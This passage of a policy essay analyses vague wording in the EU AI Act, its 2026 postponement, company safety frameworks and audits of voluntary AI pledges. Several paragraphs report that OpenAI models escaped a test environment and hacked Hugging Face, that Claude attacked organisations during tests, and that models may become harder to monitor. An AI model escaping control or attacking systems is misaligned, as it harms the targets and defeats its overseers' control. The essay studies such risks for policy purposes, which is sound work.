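The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Negotiators had hoped to agree by late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they still disagreed on the list of regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have started.

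| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, the European Union attributes the postponement to missing standards and guidance and to national governments' slowness in setting up their authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their main contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Open wording explains the missing standards and guidance but not the governments' delays, so clearer wording alone might not have saved the original dates.

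The postponement will also have lasting effects, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. According to the recitals, once a company has sold one unit, it can go on selling others of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. With the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. "Significant" is another open term, and companies will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

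### Why the Code arrived so much sooner

The Code was about ten weeks late, while the first harmonised standard was almost 18 months late. One possible reason is that the duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025 with or without a Code, so developers would have had only the text of Article 55 to follow if the drafting had failed. Companies with high-risk systems, by contrast, could reasonably hope that late standards would lead to a postponement, and they got one.

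This supports the prediction that parties settle open terms faster when delay is uncomfortable for them, but other differences between the two processes could also explain the difference in speed. The Code's chairs could decide on the wording after hearing objections, while the standards committee needed consensus, and the Code covers fewer products. There is also no evidence that anyone on the committee deliberately slowed its work.

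The Commission's proposal would have made the incentive problem worse, because a delay in the standards could also have delayed the high-risk duties. The duties would have started after a decision that standards and other support were ready, or on the dates in the table at the latest. Parliament and the Council sensibly chose fixed dates instead, although they had already shown that they were willing to move a fixed date.

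### Who gained from reopening the law

The Omnibus changed more than the timetable, and several of its changes affect who interprets the open terms.

- The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they had exempted under Article 6(3). Legislators kept the registration but removed the short summary of the company's grounds for the exemption. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public will find it harder to spot a dubious one.
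- The new definition of "safety component" depends partly on the purpose that the provider gives its system. This is clearer than before, but it gives companies more control over the answer. A component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property.
- The Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. It can no longer use this route to extend the Code to companies such as Meta that refused to sign.
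- A binding template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale became a voluntary one, due in September 2027.

Companies did not get everything they wanted from the Omnibus, which also added the ban on certain sexual images and left the computing threshold unchanged. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

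### The first use of the Commission's powers

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, require safeguards, and evaluate, restrict or recall models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

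The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents such developers, and he describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

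A more difficult case had already come to light in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post". The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious breaches was already in place, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

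In October the AI Office questioned both companies about the incidents. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

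Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both report. The text supports each side:

- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that an internal security test is exactly this.
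- Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could argue that this word would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt.

The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company intended to run such a test, although the phrase seems to fit a model that reached real companies' systems. The exemption would be harder to use if a model was already on sale when the company tested it.

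OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which covers development as well as release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so they could still argue, as Meta has, that parts of it go beyond the Act. Having signed the Code would make that argument awkward, but a company facing a large fine might make it anyway.

The Commission may soon have to choose a reading. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, it is still assessing their replies. In September, a spokesman warned that the Commission has the power to recall models but did not announce a decision to use it, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company can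 challenge any fine the Commission imposes in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

This is more than any signatory of a voluntary pledge has faced, and it supports the prediction that an outside interpreter makes open wording more useful, though the support is limited until the Commission has ruled against somebody. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of Parliament warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, a regulator may have the authority to interpret "acceptable" but depend on the company for all the facts.

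### Did open terms help the law adapt or help its opponents?

The case for flexibility is strongest for general-purpose models. The Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't mention an AI agent that escapes from a test, but in July 2025 the Code required its signatories to treat loss of control as a systemic risk, a year before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. Experts could add this requirement without asking Parliament and the Council to amend the law.

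The case that open terms gave opponents a second chance is strongest for high-risk systems. Legislators had promised that standards would explain the requirements, and when the standards were late, companies could fairly say that they did not know how to comply. That argument was much easier to win than one against the requirements themselves, such as the requirement that hiring software be accurate. Legislators then reopened the law and also changed provisions that had little to do with the missing standards.

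Precise wording would not have prevented all of this. Legislators moved a starting date, which is about as precise as a provision can be. Many of the same companies would have lobbied against detailed requirements too, perhaps harder, because they would have known the exact cost of compliance. The Act might also have failed in 2023 if negotiators had insisted on settling those details.

It seems to have mattered more whether the duties already applied while people were still arguing about the details. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, though nobody could fine them for another year, and legislators left their main duties intact. Companies with high-risk systems did not have to comply yet, so postponing their duties took nothing away from anyone who already relied on those duties.

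The rules could be postponed again in 2027. The high-risk standard on quality management was published in October 2026, but the others were still in development that month. Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies need about a year to prepare once standards are available, so the rest should already be finished if companies are to be ready by December 2027. Unless the Commission soon uses its power to write specifications itself, companies will be able to ask for another postponement with the same argument that worked in 2026.

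## Text analysis of company safety frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies write their own tests for acceptable risk, and SB 53 makes them liable for breaking their own frameworks. What either law requires of a company therefore depends partly on what the company has chosen to write. Researchers can compare companies' published frameworks with each other and with earlier versions. Anyone can check these comparisons, but they don't show how a company behaves.

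### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed comparison is probably *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company didn't mention the subject, and 100% means its text was exemplary. The criteria are weighted by importance within four areas, each of which counts for a quarter of the total.

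Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
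| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column helps to separate vagueness that companies could fix from vagueness that nobody yet knows how to fix. In governance, a company could reach 75% by copying sentences its peers have already published, since saying who sits on a risk committee requires no new research. In risk analysis, the same approach would reach only 39%, which is consistent with the methods not existing yet.

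Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, but a company that is nowhere near building a dangerous model gives up little by making strict promises.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. A full definition needs both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability, so a reader could not tell whether it would accept a 0.1% or a 5% chance of such harm. Google DeepMind wrote of "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither the risk nor the harm.

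The scores have several weaknesses:

- They are subjective. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency, but careful readers can still disagree. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, while Stelling and colleagues gave xAI a joint top score of 50% on almost the same question.
- They cover only the frameworks. A company may do more than it promises, or less. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after its framework had promised to share test results.
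- They mostly reward the presence of a commitment and not its quality. A company could score well for setting a clear threshold that is far too high.
- The scoring rules deduct marks for phrases such as "we may consider". The low totals therefore can't serve as independent evidence that such phrases are harmful.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its ranking.

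The totals are more useful for ranking texts than for judging safety. Anthropic's score of 34%, for example, doesn't mean that the company controls a third of the risk. Even the rankings depend on what the raters count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but the rating site AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Companies have also changed some of these texts. The researchers scored Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced in February 2026. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in force since July, as current. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in 2026. Quotations from 2025 show how these companies have worded their promises, but may not match what they promise today.

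### How the wording leaves the decision with the company

The phrases the researchers quote are better evidence than the totals because they show how a framework can look demanding and still leave a company free to do as it likes.

Commitments to pause are the clearest example of this ambiguity. In the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI itself would judge whether the risks met that standard, and even then the wording would permit a shutdown, not require one. OpenAI made a firmer commitment to "halt further development" of a model that reached a critical capability without adequate safeguards, but it did not say what would happen to a model that customers were already using.

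Companies also promised to work out their safeguards later. Anthropic said it would develop "plans to audit and assess" its security programme, and Google DeepMind described an "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them. Some of this delay is reasonable, because it is hard to choose such a limit for a model that doesn't exist yet.

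Uncertainty is a poor excuse for vagueness where good practice is well established. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages and named particular encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Both companies were describing ordinary information security, which other industries have practised for decades. xAI therefore had the vocabulary to be more specific, though it may have had security reasons to reveal less than Amazon did.

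The final decision usually rests with executives. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, a safeguard most companies don't provide. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Far fewer gave anyone the job of challenging those decisions, and seven scored 0% on internal audit.

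These features reinforce each other, because many frameworks combine a vague condition with a judge who gains from a lenient reading.

This could change soon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors would fill a gap that the SaferAI study found at most companies, but they will need criteria more definite than "appropriate" to audit against.

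### How relative thresholds can lower every company's bar

Companies often measure marginal risk, the risk that their model adds to some baseline. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, this is often appropriate because it shows how much difference a model makes. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all indicated that they also consider risk relative to their competitors' models, a baseline that shifts as those models change.

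A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the best public model, and that every company promises not to release a model that raises the success rate more than five percentage points above the rate with the best competing model.

1. Company A releases a model with which 15% of novices succeed. It has kept its promise.
2. Company B compares its new model with A's instead of the old one, so it can release a model that gets 20% of novices through the task.
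3. Company C compares its model with B's and releases it at 25%.
4. Company A returns with a model at 30%, which is only five points above C's.

The success rate has tripled from 10% to 30% without anyone breaking a promise or deciding that 30% was acceptable. If the companies had kept the original 10% as their baseline, B's model would already have failed the test. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is fixed in this way, at 2021.

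Safeguards can weaken in a similar way. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a competitor had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. A third company with a similar clause could then point to two competitors with weak safeguards instead of one. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

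Meta went further in the framework that the researchers scored, applying its critical threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, this covers the first company to build a model with a given dangerous ability but not the second.

A serious argument for relative thresholds is that if attackers can already get the same help from a public model, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and loses customers to a less careful competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that static thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

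This argument is fairly good for misuse, as long as the competing model is as helpful and stays available. It's much weaker for accidents, because a competitor's recklessness doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to escape human control. If six companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 6%, and each company has contributed about one percentage point of that.

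Relative thresholds also require a company to judge models and safeguards that it can't inspect. It may sincerely overestimate how dangerous its competitors' models are, and it has a commercial reason to do so.

The clauses let companies lower their standards, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate. Without one, each could follow a rule that looks sensible, and together they could reach a level of risk that none would have chosen.

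### What companies deleted

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study, so the researchers could compare the old wording with the new. The changes between Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0, and between xAI's February and August 2025 texts, lowered several scores.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: models that speed up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
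| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: competitors | No provision | Small increases in risk relative to competitors can help to justify deployment |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment, but xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted publications |
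| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "may notify" |

xAI also changed "would" to "may" in many places. "Would" is hardly the firmest verb in English, but it at least predicts what a company will do. "May" is compatible with never doing it.

Google DeepMind's old research threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 speed of AI research as an example. The new wording refers to a "substantial" increase over "historical" speed, without specifying the size of the increase or the baseline period. Suppose that AI research moved at a speed of 1 between 2020 and 2024 and 1.6 over the next two years, and that a new model raises it to 2. This is double the 2020–2024 speed, so it meets the old example exactly. But it is only 25% faster than the most recent two years, which are also "historical", and Google DeepMind could reasonably deny that this is "substantial". The old example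 was introduced by "e.g.", so it wasn't a strict rule, but it gave critics a figure to argue from.

Deleting specifics is better evidence of a deliberate choice than using vague wording from the start. A company that has always written "substantially accelerating" may not have known how to measure acceleration, whereas Google DeepMind had already written "2x" and then decided to remove it.

Google DeepMind may have dropped the doubling threshold because it learned that this was the wrong place to draw the line. But it gave no replacement figure, although a company can substitute a better one, as Anthropic did when it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six.

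Google's change from named councils to an "appropriate governance function" is harder to attribute to scientific uncertainty, because a company knows which of its committees reviews a safety decision. Google may have reorganised the committees or wanted to avoid rewriting the document each time it did, but it could have named the new ones and updated the text when necessary.

The timing of xAI's changes is more suspicious. Its February text contained specific capability thresholds that the August version omitted. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the deleted thresholds on cyberattack tests. The February text was a draft, so changes were to be expected. xAI may have removed the thresholds to avoid awkward questions about its own model, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

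These comparisons cover only two companies, and only changes that the researchers picked out as weakening the text. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, became less specific but also came to cover more risks, including harmful manipulation. The researchers would like companies to publish logs that explain each change, which would make it easier to tell whether a company had learned something or was backing away from a commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its revisions.

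### The July 2026 review

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an item from the public radio programme *Here & Now*, reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. It was based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

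The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing conditional on competitors' actions. No company scored above a C+ overall. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

The index supports the SaferAI findings, but the two reviews may not be fully independent. The index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four areas, so similar conclusions may partly reflect similar questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to check the reviewers' quotations, but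 not to dismiss them. The claim about pauses is easy to check against the texts, unlike a grade for "existential safety".

The word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which announced its change and explained it at length. It describes xAI and Google DeepMind better, at least for the 2025 revisions that the SaferAI researchers examined. However, xAI's main problem in the index was that no procedure connected its thresholds to its deployment decisions.

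The institute also examined what companies offered in place of their old pledges. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each wanted several well-resourced companies in multiple countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the index, the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing this kind of pause, since it will probably never have to pause alone.

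### Anthropic's case for flexibility

Anthropic's version 3.0 is the most important of these revisions, partly because Anthropic had made the best-known promise. In version 2.2, the company committed "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

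The old promise stated clearly what Anthropic would do, but it was already weaker than it sounded because Anthropic decided what was "acceptable", which left it vague about when the company would have to act. The clause about competitors without safeguards weakened it further. Still, a critic could have pointed to a plainly dangerous model and asked why the company had not stopped.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the world might end up less safe. The careful company would also lose influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would create agreement about when AI was dangerous, but it said the tests were too inconclusive for that and governments had moved slowly. A company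 acting alone might also be unable to reach the highest levels of security.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could instead have defined the missing safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, and then claimed to have kept its promise. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This deserves some credit, because critics have something to object to when a company openly withdraws a promise, but may end up arguing about wording when it reinterprets one.

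Some defenders of flexibility also argue that rigid promises distort risk assessment. Suppose a company must stop development once its staff conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is mixed, as it usually is, and stopping would cost the company billions, the staff have a strong reason to find that the model falls just short or that the safeguards are just good enough. Pilots face a similar problem if being frank with a doctor could end their careers. Staff can be more honest about high risk if finding it doesn't automatically stop development.

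In place of the old commitment, version 3.0 relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of dated goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was for Anthropic to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bug bounties. This goal is much more specific than "appropriate safeguards", and readers can see whether the company missed the date. But Anthropic grades its own progress and can change a goal, provided it records the change.

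Critics have answered the case for flexibility in several ways. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, Anthropic's reasons may be sincere but explain little, since any company under the same pressure would have found reasons. Model Republic adds that the account given by Holden Karnofsky, an advocate of if-then commitments who now works at Anthropic, suggests the pressure is real.

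The prediction was right about the outcome, but not necessarily about the cause. A company might drop a promise because keeping it had become expensive, because it had turned out to be unwise, or both. Anthropic's argument about competitors is partly about cost.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made the stronger accusation that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The order of events supports this only in part. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one in September 2025, so neither company was copying a decision Anthropic announced in February 2026. Anthropic's retreat may have made it harder to ask those companies to reverse course.

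Anthropic's own account of how it influences competitors makes this worry harder to dismiss. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff and customers because of it, and so pushes competitors to follow. If companies do respond to each other this way, they will probably also notice when the leader drops a practice.

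The argument about distortion is also incomplete, because it shows only that people shouldn't judge a threshold when an honest answer would hurt them. A company can solve this by removing the consequence, as Anthropic did, or by keeping its promise and having someone else judge the threshold. Anthropic has taken small steps towards the second solution. In version 3.2 of its framework, from April 2026, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, to request an external review. Removing the consequence also didn't end the arguments about interpretation. In April 2026, two months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic rejected the "very literal reading" of its weapons threshold.

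Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, puts the delay at six weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

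This is good evidence against the simplest criticism, that a company without a binding promise will never accept a costly delay. But the delay applies to releases, while the old commitment also covered training. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down and has proposed legislation that includes speed limits on self-improving AI. The delay ends when Anthropic is "satisfied". If it had released the model on schedule, or if it declares itself satisfied in January after very little progress, nobody could show from the text that it had broken a promise.

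## Audits of conduct under joint pledges

If vague wording weakens commitments, companies probably keep vague promises less often than precise ones. This is hard to test because anyone scoring a vague promise must first decide what it requires, and so ends up scoring a more precise promise than the one the company made. Joint pledges are probably the best way to test it, since many companies sign the same words.

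### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's invitation. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all sixteen on what they had published by the end of 2024.

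The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

Some of the low scores are poor evidence of how hard the companies tried. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had only five months before the cut-off. Palantir mainly sells data-analysis software, so a promise to guard the weights of powerful new models hardly applied to it. The researchers conclude that some commitments did not suit some signatories.

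The scores are based on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. A company got a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. OpenAI's score is equivalent to 25 of the 30 points and Apple's to four.

The seventh commitment, on risks to society, shows how much judgement this involves. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks proactively. The researchers turned this into four questions. The table illustrates two ways to answer each, but these are not the researchers' own criteria.

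| Does the company... | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| empower its trust and safety teams? | It has such a team | The team can delay a release |
| advance AI safety research? | It has published a paper | It funds a lasting programme and publishes unflattering results |
| advance privacy? | Users can opt out of having their chats used for training | It removes personal data before training |
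| protect children? | Its terms of use set a minimum age | It checks ages and tests how its models respond to children |

A company with an advisory safety team, one paper, an opt-out and a minimum age in its terms would score 100% on the lenient tests and 0% on the strict ones. These four questions account for 13 percentage points of the total score, as much as Apple scored overall. The researchers wrote more specific criteria whenever scorers disagreed. This was sensible, but it meant that the researchers decided what the companies had promised.

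No indicator covers the vaguest parts of the commitment, namely the promise to manage risks proactively and the reference to bias and discrimination in its title. These parts were also lost in the conversion, so the audit can't show whether companies kept them.

The indicators kept other open-ended terms unchanged. For example, one indicator covers whether a company works with standards bodies "as appropriate" on ways to identify AI-generated content, so a company that did no such work could claim that none was appropriate.

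The commitments also contained a relative threshold. For the companies that signed in July 2023, promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Inflection, a start-up whose models never clearly surpassed GPT-4, could therefore argue that it broke no promise even though it scored zero for protecting model weights. For the companies that signed in September, the threshold was each company's own best model. The researchers scored every company on every indicator regardless of these thresholds, which makes the scores easy to compare, but a low score doesn't always mean that a company broke a commitment.

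### Failing to act and failing to disclose

A zero in this audit can mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and kept quiet about it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. For the other seven, the score roughly combines two rates:

score = share of promised actions that companies took × share of those that they documented in public

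A score of 17% on weight security could mean that companies did 85% of what they promised and documented a fifth of it, or that they did only a fifth and documented 85% of that. In the first case the public would have little to worry about, but in the second most of the industry would have been leaving its most valuable files poorly protected.

The three indicators for this commitment cover cybersecurity, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the model weights. Companies have an unusually good reason to stay silent about these measures, since a detailed account of any of them could help a thief. Still, the sixteen companies together earned only about 8 of the 48 available points, and a company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without giving details that would help someone evade it.

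The researchers scored companies only on what they disclosed about themselves, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They argue that this was fairer because each company controlled its own score. But it also means a point isn't proof of good conduct, since a company that described a strong security programme and ran a weak one would get full marks.

The audit also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, tested its models with outside experts before 2023 and might have continued without the pledge. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge to explain what they did for each commitment, which would help show whether they had changed their behaviour.

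### Do vaguer promises get worse results?

The audit provides no evidence that companies keep specific promises better than vague ones. The promise to protect model weights was one of the more specific, naming an insider-threat programme and restricted access, yet it had the worst score. A promise to "support initiatives" that help citizens understand AI is so loose that a small donation might satisfy it. Vagueness can easily raise a company's score in an audit like this, because almost any activity counts as evidence.

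These promises also differ in cost and visibility, as well as in precision. Protecting weights is expensive and mostly invisible, while funding a training course is cheap and attracts publicity. If companies score lower on protecting weights, either difference could explain the result. Companies also influence the wording, and they have the most reason to insist on vague terms where they expect to fall short. Vague promises could then have worse records even if the wording had no effect on behaviour.

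A better study would have independent readers rate how vague each promise was before anyone scored the companies, and then have people with inside access judge what the companies did. It would also need many more promises. With eight, the correlation between vagueness and performance would have to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Treating the 30 indicators as separate promises would lower that threshold to about 0.36, but this would be misleading because scores on indicators from the same commitment tend to rise and fall together.

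For now, these audits can show how many companies left public evidence of doing something that fits their promise, but not whether more precise wording would have made the companies behave better.

### What trackers could score after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 come closer to a natural comparison because they combine an exact deadline with some very open-ended terms. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025.

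Outsiders could easily check which signatories had published frameworks. METR keeps a list, and by March 2025 it included ten of the sixteen original signatories. Mistral, IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing. Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, which both joined the pledge later, had also published frameworks.

Even this count depends on whether to include xAI's document, which was a draft and applied only to future models that the company had not started to develop. Ten of the sixteen companies published if a draft counts, and nine if it doesn't. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six. The strict and lenient scores differ by only about six percentage points, compared with 100 for the hypothetical company in the White House example.

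The deadline seems to have had some effect, although missing it carried no penalty. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February. This counts a little against the prediction that deadlines achieve little without consequences, though facing ministers and journalists at the summit was a consequence of a sort, which six companies accepted by missing the deadline.

The key clause is much harder to score. Companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". On a lenient reading, a company keeps this promise by describing a capability it wouldn't accept without safeguards, and most of the published frameworks do this. On a strict reading, the company must say how likely and how severe a harm has to be before it counts as intolerable. Probably no company passes the strict reading, because all twelve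 frameworks in SaferAI's study defined their risk tolerance poorly.

In their firmest promise, companies agreed not to build or release models whose risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated", in the words of the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Her summary is fair, but under the pledge each company sets the thresholds for judging what is sufficient. METR found that some companies never wrote a condition for halting development into their frameworks. Nobody can test whether the others will keep theirs until a company announces that its model has crossed its threshold and that its safeguards are inadequate.

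Failing to disclose is also harder to criticise under the Seoul pledge than under the White House one. Companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their Seoul commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself whether the exception applies, so a company that discloses nothing may be able to claim that it has complied.

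### When was Gemini 2.5 Pro released?

A dispute over one of Google's models shows how one ordinary word can leave a seemingly precise promise open to interpretation. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to publish reports on safety tests, limitations and effects on society for "all new significant model public releases".

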